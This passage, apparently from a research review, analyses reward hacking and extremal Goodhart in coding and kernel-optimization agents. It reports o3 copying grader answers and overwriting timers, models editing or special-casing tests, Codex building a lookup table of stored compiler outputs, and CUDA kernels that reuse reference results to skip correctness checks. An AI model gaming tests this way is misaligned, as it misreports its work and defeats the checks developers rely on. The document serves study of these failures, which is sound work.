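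Making the test files read-only was particularly effective at reducing cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by editing tests. Under stronger optimization for passing, it could have switched to special-casing, so the drop in cheating suggests that the optimization was fairly weak.

The strongest support for the objection is that clearer instructions eliminated the cheating in one experiment. Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 episodes. In the matching episodes without the guidance, the five models that had cheated did so 88 per cent of the time. The original prompt contained two incompatible requirements without ranking them, and the agents' behaviour seems to reflect uncertainty about which mattered more to the user.

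The added guidance both ranked the instructions and gave the agent permission to fail. Zhong and colleagues tested something closer to permission to fail alone, by letting agents stop and ask a person for help when they found an error in the task. GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Many of these agents apparently cheated because they had no other way to finish. Clearer instructions also helped some models more than others. The strictest prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but o3 still cheated on 33 per cent of them.

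Uncertainty about conflicting instructions can't explain hacks on tasks that have an honest solution, such as the tasks in METR's 2025 report. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to copy the grader's answer followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably claimed that its hacks were what the user wanted, so it did not always recognize the difference. Human testers almost never hacked these tasks in the same way, even though METR paid them more for better scores. METR knows of one case, but notes that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clocks late.

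METR also varied the instructions for a task that involved speeding up a training script, running o3 twenty times with each version. In 80 per cent of runs with the original wording, o3's first response described a plan to hack. The rate was still 80 per cent when the prompt said not to cheat, and 95 per cent when it asked for methods the task's designer likely intended. Asking o3 not to "reward hack" lowered the rate to 70 per cent, only two runs fewer than with the original wording. Two smaller experiments had mixed results. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a one-week project, clarified instructions did not reduce hacking, but a prompt that described the situation more fully cut it from ten runs in ten to three. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* found that o3 often hacked even when told not to, although models were quite sensitive to the prompt.

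In the last version of its prompt, METR told o3 that researchers working on Alzheimer's disease would use the script and asked it not to take any shortcuts. o3 still planned to hack the task in 14 of 20 runs, though METR concedes that the model may have recognised the scenario as contrived.

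## Extremal Goodhart: how it arises and where it has been measured

Extremal Goodhart can occur without an agent changing the measure, for example by editing a test. Even when every candidate is an honest attempt, the score can become a bad guide because selection has moved to candidates unlike the ordinary ones.

### Two routes out of the ordinary range

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart arises. In the first, *model insufficiency*, the regulator's rule is only roughly right even for ordinary cases. This may be because those cases cover too narrow a range to reveal the true relation, or because someone preferred a simpler measure. Their example from machine learning is a curve fitted with too few terms.

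Suppose the true value of an explanation is L − L²/20, where L is its length in hundreds of words, and a judge has only seen explanations of up to 200 words. Within that range the squared term subtracts at most a tenth of L, so a judge that scores only length looks nearly perfect. But the true value peaks at 1,000 words and falls to zero at 2,000, where the judge's score is twice as high as at the peak.

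In a *change of regime*, one rule holds for ordinary cases and a different one holds for extreme cases. This can happen because the instrument becomes inaccurate, like the wind gauge that reads too low in a gale, or because the relationship itself changes. For example, the relation between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, so a rule that is correct near the ground fails higher up. Both can happen if the developer selects versions of her date library for speed. Her timer may not register anything under a millisecond, or the only way to get below a certain running time may be to stop checking for invalid dates.

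A larger model or more data from the ordinary range can reduce model insufficiency, though Manheim and Garrabrant warn that the exact form of a relation is hard to detect from a limited range. More data from the ordinary range will not reveal a change of regime outside it, so that problem needs a different repair.

### Running into a limit

A limit on the possible options can also make the goal value fall as selection on the proxy gets stronger, as in Garrabrant's model of a correlated normal distribution cut off at a large circle. Suppose the proxy and the goal each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and no option lies more than 5 standard deviations from the centre. The option with the highest proxy score among ten has an expected goal value of about 1.2. This expected value peaks at about 2.7 with roughly ten thousand options. With a billion options, the winner lies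 near the edge of the circle and its expected goal value falls to about 1.8. It approaches zero as the number of options grows without limit. Sampling a billion options is infeasible if each one requires running an agent.

The goal can start to fall much sooner when an optimizer moves directly towards higher proxy scores. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation. It describes an agent's behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the goal each rise steadily in a fixed direction through it. If the two directions are less than a right angle apart, following the proxy at first raises the goal too. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along it, and the direction that still raises the proxy may now lower the goal.

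For instance, an agent might have ten hours to divide between fixing bugs and adding features. Each hour on bugs is worth 2 points to the developer and each hour on features 1, but the proxy reverses these weights. While some hours are unallocated, adding time to either task raises both the goal and the proxy. If the agent follows the proxy's steepest increase, it has allocated all ten hours when it reaches 3.3 on bugs and 6.7 on features, for a goal score of 13.3 and a proxy score of 16.7. After that, it can raise the proxy only by moving time from bugs to features, until all ten hours are on features and the proxy score is 20 but the goal score is 10.

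The goal falls in this example because the ten hours run out. Both measures keep their meaning, and no output is strange. Each new face that the agent reaches is another chance for the goal to fall. Karwowski and colleagues use this to explain why more optimization makes a fall more likely and why a proxy that points in nearly the same direction as the goal makes it less likely.

The researchers tested for the effect in small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. For each world they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the goal, and blended the two to make proxies at different distances from the goal. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the score on the goal first rose and then fell as optimization increased. That figure includes drops of any size and depends on how the proxies were blended, so it can't be used to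 estimate how often the effect occurs with real graders. The agents were not language models, and a standard algorithm computed their behaviour from a full description of the world. The result does show that the effect can occur without a specially designed proxy, since these proxies were made from random reward functions.

### A rare hack under best-of-n

A proxy can also rank ordinary outputs correctly but fail on one rare kind. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible outputs. The proxy is a weighted average of true quality and a spurious feature, and one of the outputs, the hack, has far more of the spurious feature than the other two.

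| Output | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary outputs, the proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with quality, so it looks trustworthy. Gans uses the example to show the effect of reinforcement learning. The following best-of-n calculation uses his numbers but is not in his paper.

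The hack wins unless all n draws miss it, which happens with probability 0.98ⁿ. The mediocre output wins only if every draw is mediocre, with probability 0.49ⁿ. In all other cases the good output wins. The expected quality is therefore

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

| Candidates (n) | Chance that the hack wins | Expected proxy score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
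| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 35 | 51% | 0.630 | 0.647 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Having a few candidates to choose from helps because the selector can avoid the mediocre output. Choosing from nineteen gives slightly worse results than using just one, and with 35 the selector picks the hack about half the time. The proxy score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

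The same reasoning applies to any hack that outscores everything else. If its base rate is p, it wins among n candidates with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches one half at about n = 0.7/p. For a hack that appears once in ten thousand outputs, an even chance of winning takes about 7,000 candidates, and for one that appears once in twenty, it takes 14. The 2 per cent hack appears in about half of all random samples of 35 outputs. When it does, a person who reads the whole sample sees one oddity among many good outputs, whereas a user who receives only the top-scoring output gets the hack.

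The same hack affects reinforcement learning differently because the size of its lead in proxy score matters, and here that lead is only 0.02 points. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal trained model multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(proxy/λ). As λ shrinks, expected quality first rises to about 0.86, near λ = 0.035. The model doesn't hack half the time until λ falls to about 0.006. If the hack scored a perfect 1.0, best-of-n would behave exactly as before because it uses only the ranking, but the model trained at λ = 0.035 would hack more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

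### Gold and proxy reward models

The standard measurement of a turn in language models comes from Gao and colleagues in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they replaced human judgement with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized a GPT-3 model's answers against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

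The gold score rose and then fell, under best-of-n and under reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R is the gain in gold score, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates and ran the one with 60,000 afterwards, so that run tested the formula's prediction. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance, or four times the KL. A curve that peaked at 32 candidates, or 2.5 nats, would have lost its whole gain by about 60,000 candidates, or 10 nats. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the whole gain is lost at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

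Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up better under optimization. More training comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. This pattern fits model insufficiency, since a better-fitted proxy should stay accurate further from the ordinary range. The size of the optimized model mattered less, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

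They also related their curves to the four variants. Independent, normally distributed noise would only slow the rise of the gold score, so they interpret the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They expect extremal Goodhart to mostly account for the β term, which bends the curve down. In their example, a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

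This division is their interpretation, and they did not test it separately. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so the slope in the comparison is approximate. They expect causal effects to look like regressional ones in such data. For example, if informative answers happen to be long, the proxy may learn to reward length. They also allow that noise with a different distribution could explain the fall.

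One of their calculations suggests a way to separate the two terms. Suppose the researchers collect fresh comparisons and retrain the proxy k times along the way, so that each stage covers a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same at every stage, the final gold score under reinforcement learning is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining reduces the loss from the β term but not from the α term. So if retraining on fresh labels fixes a failure, that failure is more likely to be extremal than regressional.

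The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgment, and Gao and colleagues point out that the experiment measures only the gap between the two models. They also warn that reward models may share errors, in which case the gold score would understate the damage.

### Stopping before the turn

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found the same rise and fall with other models. They used the small model Pythia to generate 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold standard. They then trained much smaller proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 of the gold model's comparisons, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs the true score rose and then fell as n grew. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered the true score from the start, so it was best not to select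 at all.

Their remedy is to hedge, which means selecting less aggressively on the proxy. The simplest hedge is a smaller n. *Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. A setting λ controls how strongly it favors them. At zero, every candidate is equally likely, and at very high values the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. They also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of candidates and keeps the best. It comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal trade-off between proxy score and KL, with only one setting to tune.

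An algorithm called HedgeTune uses a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores to find the setting at which slightly more selection stops improving the true score. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy that was correct for all but the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers, where a higher proxy score meant a worse answer. With about 50 or more candidates, well-tuned soft best-of-n earned roughly 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

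If the sample's true scores come from a stronger AI judge, as the researchers suggest, the tuning can be only as accurate as that judge. The sample also has to contain the hack. A sample of 100 outputs has an 87 per cent chance of including Gans's hack, which occurs in 2 per cent of outputs, but would almost certainly miss one that occurs once in ten thousand. If the sample misses the hack, the user will tune n on data in which more selection always helps.

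HedgeTune also relies on a theorem that, under best-of-n, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose outputs are good if their proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and worthless otherwise. A single candidate is good 41 per cent of the time, the best of three 63 per cent, the best of 25 only 29 per cent, and the best of 100 again 63 per cent, so the curve turns twice. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if true quality rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. Without a condition like this, an algorithm that searches for a turning point could settle on the low point between the two rises.

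The Qwen Team's models wrote longer and longer web pages for static AI judges, which resembles the failure that Gao and colleagues feared answer length could cause. But to show that the pages' quality eventually began to fall, someone would have to track it through the training run.

### Thin and heavy tails

Noise alone can make the goal fall if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a proxy that equals the goal plus an independent error. The effect of stronger selection on the goal depends on the error's tail, meaning how fast the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows.

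A candidate that is one point better needs an error one point smaller to reach the same very high score. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 4 is about 110 times as likely as one above 5, which gives the better candidate a large advantage. That advantage grows as the required score rises, so harder selection keeps finding better candidates. If errors are exponential with a mean of 1, the advantage is always a factor of about 2.7, and harder selection eventually brings no further gain. If errors follow a power law in which the probability of exceeding a given size falls with the cube of that size, an error above 99 is only 3 per cent more likely than one above 100. At that level, a candidate's quality hardly affects its chance of being selected.

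| Goal | Error | What happens to the goal as selection gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | It rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | It rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | It keeps rising, and the proxy stays informative |

Heavy-tailed errors severely limit how selective one can safely be. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule, if the error is heavy-tailed and the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, keeping less than the top 49 per cent of candidates may be harmful. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. With log-normal errors, which are also heavy-tailed, their computations suggest that the goal rises, falls and rises again, though they doubt that the numbers are reliable.

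When errors are independent of true quality, best-of-n selection may gain nothing, but its winner is on average at least as good as a random pick. This is because raising a candidate's true quality while its error stays the same can only improve its chance of winning. In Gans's example, expected quality falls below its starting value of 0.743 only because the largest error belongs to the worst output.

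Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still rises without limit as the proxy increases, whatever the correlation between goal and error. They call this case benign, although the proxy loses its correlation with the goal among the top scorers.

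In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is low. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum. Oddly, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, because in this model a given large error then implies an even lower goal. The outcome therefore depends on how error and goal are related as well as on the thickness of the tail. This is a single constructed example, and they do not claim that the pattern is general.

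A KL penalty may not prevent extremal Goodhart. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that if the proxy is heavy-tailed, some model always combines an arbitrarily high proxy score with a small KL penalty and low true reward. Suppose one in a trillion of the original model's outputs has a proxy score of 10,000, and training raises that share to 1 per cent. These outputs add 100 points to the average score, yet the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.22 nats. The model behaves as it did before training in the other 99 per cent of cases, so quality barely improves.

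### Which assumptions a test suite meets

A test suite violates the main assumption behind the heavy-tail results because its score has a ceiling. The developer's library can pass at most 50 tests. An output that appears 1 per cent of the time can therefore add at most half a test to the average, so the calculation with the score of 10,000 has no counterpart here. The goal and the error are also bounded if she measures the goal by how many of her original tests the library really passes.

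The assumption that the error is independent of the true number of passes also fails. Among versions that score 50, the error is 50 minus the true number of passes, so the worst versions have the largest errors. Random flakiness in the tests is closer to independent noise, and a ceiling keeps its effect small. Repeated runs of an agent from the same starting point satisfy the assumption that candidates are independent draws, but a search loop that refines its best candidate violates it. Test suites also produce ties, which the theorem about turning points rules out.

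If a research agent's score is a program's old running time divided by its new one, a broken timer can raise the score without limit, so a heavy-tailed score distribution is plausible. If the score is the number of seconds saved, it can't exceed the original running time. Best-of-n picks the same program under both scores because they rank programs identically. Reinforcement learning averages scores, so it could behave very differently under the two.

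Theeg closest to a test suite that El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss is a proxy with no long upper tail. A version of the library that passed every test might corrupt years of stored records, and the suite would score it no higher than a good repair. The harm from selection would then depend mostly on how low the goal's value can fall. They call this speculative because their theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, and here it is not.

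Gans's example is a better model of a test suite. All its scores are bounded and its worst output has the highest score, yet performance on the goal still rises and then falls with a few dozen candidates. The example is invented, however. The curves measured by Gao and colleagues and by Khalaf and colleagues establish the statistical form of extremal Goodhart for reward models, using a larger reward model as a proxy for the goal. Neither group optimized against a test suite.

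## Whether agents show the extremal form forecast for strong optimizers

Selecting answers more strongly for high reward-model scores first improves their quality and then lowers it. Writers on AI risk predicted a more serious failure, in which a powerful optimizer causes a disaster by pursuing a slightly wrong proxy. Whether coding and research agents show any sign of this depends on exactly what the forecast claims.

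### The forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse". *Goodhart's Curse* starts from the optimizer's curse, which extends the winner's curse to any choice among estimated values. Suppose five actions are worth 10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 2, and five others are worth −20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 100. One of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about 90 per cent of the time.

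When an AI maximizes a proxy for human values, the options with the highest scores are unusually likely to be ones that the proxy overrates. This requires a wide search but no hostile motive. A more powerful AI searches more options and can find smaller flaws in the proxy, so *Goodhart's Curse* predicts that the problem will get worse as AI becomes more capable.

In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky illustrates the winning options with an AI that learned to produce smiles from pictures of smiling people. It might fill space with microscopic smiley faces, because it maximizes the number of smiles and their size doesn't count, so it makes each one as small as possible. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes.

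The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, describes it as an AI doing what people ask in a destructive way that they did not foresee. An AI asked to make people smile might act directly on their facial muscles, even if it knew what they meant, because its goal is the smile. According to an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom thinks a rule against interfering with facial muscles would not prevent perverse instantiation.

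Capping the score may not prevent extreme behavior. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent gets a score of 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets would give it a 99.9 per cent chance of success. It can raise that to 99.99 per cent by making copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, which floods the building.

Yudkowsky expects such failures to be much milder in less advanced agents. He warns that developers may fix the early cases and wrongly conclude that they have solved the problem. *Goodhart's Curse* also concedes that nobody had convincingly worked out exactly when the curse applies.

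The forecast contains two claims that need different evidence. The modest claim is that performance on the goal eventually falls as optimization pressure rises, which Gao and colleagues' reward-model curves already support for language models. The strong claim is that maximizing the proxy is disastrous for the goal and leaves people far worse off than if nobody had optimized. A curve that loses only part of its earlier gain supports the modest claim but not the strong one.

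### A proof of unbounded loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of the strong claim. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The person gives a robot a proxy that rewards only some of them, and the robot keeps raising the proxy until it reaches its maximum, or without limit if there is no maximum.

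If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could score higher by lowering one slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. This does little harm if the minimum is tolerable.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit, meaning that optimizing the proxy eventually leads to an outcome at least as bad as any one could name. The first is that, for any level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for any incomplete proxy that always rises with the attributes it rewards, and for any search method the robot uses.

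The harm from optimizing one attribute depends on how low the neglected one can go. Suppose, for example, that the developer wants her date library to be fast and to check dates carefully. An amount x of either is worth 1 − 2⁻ˣ to her, and the two amounts can add up to at most 10. With 5 of each, the library is worth 1.94. If the agent optimizes speed alone and checking can't go below zero, the value falls to about 1.0. If checking can fall to −10, because the library can start corrupting stored records, speed rises to 20 and the value falls to −1,022.

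A coding task in a sealed directory resembles the version with a floor at zero, because a feature that the tests omit is at worst missing or broken. The theorem applies more strongly when an agent can reach something valuable that its score doesn't measure.

The possible loss is also limited in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration. A recommendation system produces advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy rewards only revenue and engagement. If the system starts at 3, 3, 6.4 and 6.4, the total value is 18.8. It can rise to 20 if the system makes all four equal, but it falls to 14.1 at the proxy's maximum. The loss is limited because no attribute can go below −10. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources, but here lowering one below zero uses more resources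 because its square grows, so the example illustrates the modest claim.

The paper also describes ways to avoid the loss. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, and the proxy values the rewarded ones as the person does, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. The person can also revise the proxy regularly so that it rewards the attributes whose improvement is currently worth most for the resources required. This guarantees progress if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too fast between revisions. A developer who reads the agent's code and adds a test for each new failure is doing something similar, and the theorem predicts disaster only when nobody updates the proxy.

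Even a small error in the proxy can make an agent fail at its task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy wrongly rewards the intermediate goal one twentieth as much as the final goal, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying at the intermediate goal, so it rarely if ever completes the task.

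### The gap in SpecBench

In May 2026, researchers at Weco AI released *SpecBench*, the benchmark of long coding tasks mentioned earlier. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each visible test covers one feature, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. *SpecBench* defines the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

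Agents scored close to 100 per cent on the visible tests in most settings, but the gap tended to grow with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points (28 in the abstract) for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000.

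Some of this gap would exist even if no agent had tuned its code to the tests. Suppose each feature works 97 per cent of the time, failures are independent, and a held-out test needs five features at once. That test would pass 86 per cent of the time, 11 points below a test of one feature. Larger programs have more connections between their parts, so honest mistakes could also widen the gap as programs grow.

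The researchers also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without using the researchers' tests. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The compiler's developers had relied on a large test suite that contains only valid programs.

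In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the test suite left out an attribute that users want, and the compiler did poorly on it. But the compiler may never have had these checks, so optimization may not have reduced that attribute. Neglecting an untested feature is a milder failure than the one the theorem describes, in which a robot gives up one attribute to gain more of another.

### The compiler that stored its answers

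The strongest candidate for an extremal effect comes from another compiler. A search program called AIDE ran the Codex agent repeatedly and used the visible test score to choose which version to refine. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. A later version was a 2,900-line lookup table. Codex had run the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs for the table to return. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE chose it over the genuine compiler.

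AIDE's result fits a change of regime. Among genuine compilers, one that passes more visible tests will usually compile more programs correctly. By the time its visible score reached 97 per cent, AIDE had moved to a different kind of program, for which that score no longer predicted held-out performance. The held-out score fell from 43 per cent to zero. This didn't take an enormous sample, since *SpecBench* searches typically ran for two to four hours. If the extremal label is right, the effect can appear in a small search.

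The case against calling this extremal is that Codex built the table deliberately, and AIDE only had to keep it. In the simplest extremal models, harder selection instead finds an unusual candidate that happened to be in the sample. Storing the answers to known inputs is large-scale special-casing, so it resembles causal Goodhart. A single attempt by an agent inclined to special-case could have produced the same table without any outer search.

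One could separate the two explanations by repeating the search with the same budget and a filter that rejects programs with stored answers. If genuine compilers then win and their held-out scores keep rising, the earlier failure depended on that one trick. Yudkowsky's account predicts that another strange, extreme solution would win instead, because forbidding one perverse solution leaves similar ones available.

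Either way, the case supports only the modest claim. Codex started from a skeleton of functions with no working compiler, so a held-out score of zero leaves the developer roughly where she began. She has lost a half-finished compiler and may be misled about what she has. That could cause harm if she ships the result, but the search did not damage anything she had before it began.

### Longer search and more capable models

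If optimization pressure causes the gap, more search should widen it. Results on *SpecBench* partly support this. Codex and Claude Code started with fairly small gaps that clearly widened in later steps. The 90th percentile stayed high throughout and often rose. The typical gap changed less under Autoresearch, the search method based on Karpathy's loop.

The published curves plot only the gap between the visible and held-out scores, so they don't show how much of its increase came from a drop in the held-out score. Once the visible score reaches its ceiling, however, the gap can widen only if the held-out score falls, which would be the downturn that the modest claim predicts.

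Other comparisons suggest that search wasn't the main cause. Claude Code's gap was about 43 to 48 points under all three search methods. AIDE gave Codex its best held-out score but gave OpenCode, another agent, its largest gap. The researchers conclude that the search method mattered less than the model's ability.

More capable models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores. Both strong and weak models scored nearly full marks on the visible tests, but models with lower scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, did much worse on the held-out tests. Deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately without building the shared parts the features needed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined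 table. *SpecBench* does not classify this failure as deliberate reward hacking.

These failures are as much evidence of incapacity as of optimization. A weak model may be able to write twenty separate functions but not design a system that connects them. The visible tests may also have drawn its effort away from the design, since they rewarded only separate features. An experimenter could measure the tests' effect by giving the same model the specification without them. If its held-out score is just as low, the tests did not reduce it.

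Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the visible tests covered it. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth 9 points. On the compiler task, the same change widened the gap by 25 points. The researchers suggest that the agent struggled to meet many conflicting demands in closely connected code.

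The smaller gaps in stronger models seem to contradict the prediction that the curse worsens with power, but measuring pass rates may hide the effect. Every reference program in *SpecBench* passes all the visible and held-out tests, so a perfect compiler would score at least as high as the best lookup table. Cheating can therefore beat only unfinished work on the visible score, and more capable agents leave less work unfinished. In Yudkowsky's examples, by contrast, the perverse solution scores higher than anything people would want.

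Impossible and faulty tasks are closer to those examples, because no honest program can match the score of one that special-cases the tests. Some of Gabor and colleagues' faulty problems required one arbitrarily chosen answer out of several valid ones. Even a better model could hardly guess which, so it would still have an incentive to cheat.

### Scores without a ceiling

A test suite's score has a maximum, so selecting on it cannot produce an extreme proxy value. Selection can still produce an extreme strategy, as in the cauldron example, if an agent goes to great lengths to make a full score more certain. *SpecBench* sorts its programs into genuine solutions, separate features that don't combine, missed edge cases and deliberate exploits. None of these categories describes an agent that already had a full score and took drastic steps to protect it.

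Speed-up scores have no such ceiling. Research agents often try to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and the score is usually the old running time divided by the new one. The hardware limits how large a real speed-up can be. If a kernel has to read 400 megabytes from memory that delivers 2 terabytes per second, it needs at least 0.2 milliseconds. If the original kernel took 1 millisecond, the largest real speed-up is fivefold, and a reported speed-up of 50 must mean that the new kernel skipped some of the work.

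The best-known case is Sakana AI's claim in February 2025 that its AI CUDA Engineer produced code 10 to 100 times faster than the standard PyTorch version. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. The company then said that its system had exploited the evaluation code's use of memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system's search combined a language model with evolutionary selection, so a kernel that avoided the check could be selected and used as an example for later ones.

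*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), a follow-up from Sakana AI, gives examples of cheating kernels that pass the checks of KernelBench, a common benchmark, with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains one way this could happen. KernelBench runs a correct reference kernel just before the agent's kernel, so the agent's code could reuse the reference kernel's results instead of computing its own. KernelBench also marked a faulty kernel as correct, partly because its random inputs varied too little in shape or memory layout.

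*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes another trick, in which a kernel computes its output once, returns the stored copy in later runs, and still passes the correctness checks. After finding such cases, the researchers wrote explicit rules against them.

These kernels show that an unlimited score can reach extreme values, but they aren't clear cases of extremal Goodhart. They also differ from METR's tests, where o3 overwrote the timer, because here the timer could work properly while the kernel avoided the computation being timed. Using fresh inputs on every run and giving the reference kernel a separate memory space would stop the known tricks without weakening the search for speed. The cases resemble test editing and special-casing in that respect.

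Some very large speed-ups may be real. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* also reports gains of 816 to 5,366 times over one range of input sizes, and attributes them to a fast path that rearranges indices and does work that grows only with the batch size and the number of items selected. These gains could be genuine if the old kernel did far more work than those inputs required, but someone would have to check the kernel in actual use to be sure.

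*The FM Agent* (2025) reports less dramatic speed-ups, of between 2.08 and 20.77 times. The team set an error tolerance a hundred times smaller than KernelBench's and checked that the generated kernels did not rely on PyTorch's built-in operations. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that an agent can optimize an unbounded score quite hard and still produce useful kernels.

An earlier study by the Weco AI team, reproduced in an appendix to *SpecBench*, comes closer to testing for an extremal effect. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up kernels that the researchers timed in isolation. The researchers then tested whether each kernel sped up a complete program for training a model. The share of tasks in which the kernel ran faster in isolation but training didn't speed up rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. The study reports an overall rate of 73.8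 per cent and doesn't explain why this is higher than the figure after 100 steps.

One would expect that trend if early steps find real improvements and later ones improve only the result on the isolated test. But the study counts any kernel that fails to speed up training as reward hacking, and that may include kernels with nothing wrong with them. If a kernel takes 2 per cent of the training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1 per cent faster, a gain that ordinary variation in timing could hide. The study also groups kernels that fail to help with those that break or slow training, and only the latter could support the strong claim.

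Mathematical search is a cleaner comparison. A system such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes programs that construct mathematical objects, and an automatic checker scores each object. When the checker is exact, the score can be the goal itself and an extreme value is a discovery, but an approximate checker makes a true extremal effect possible.

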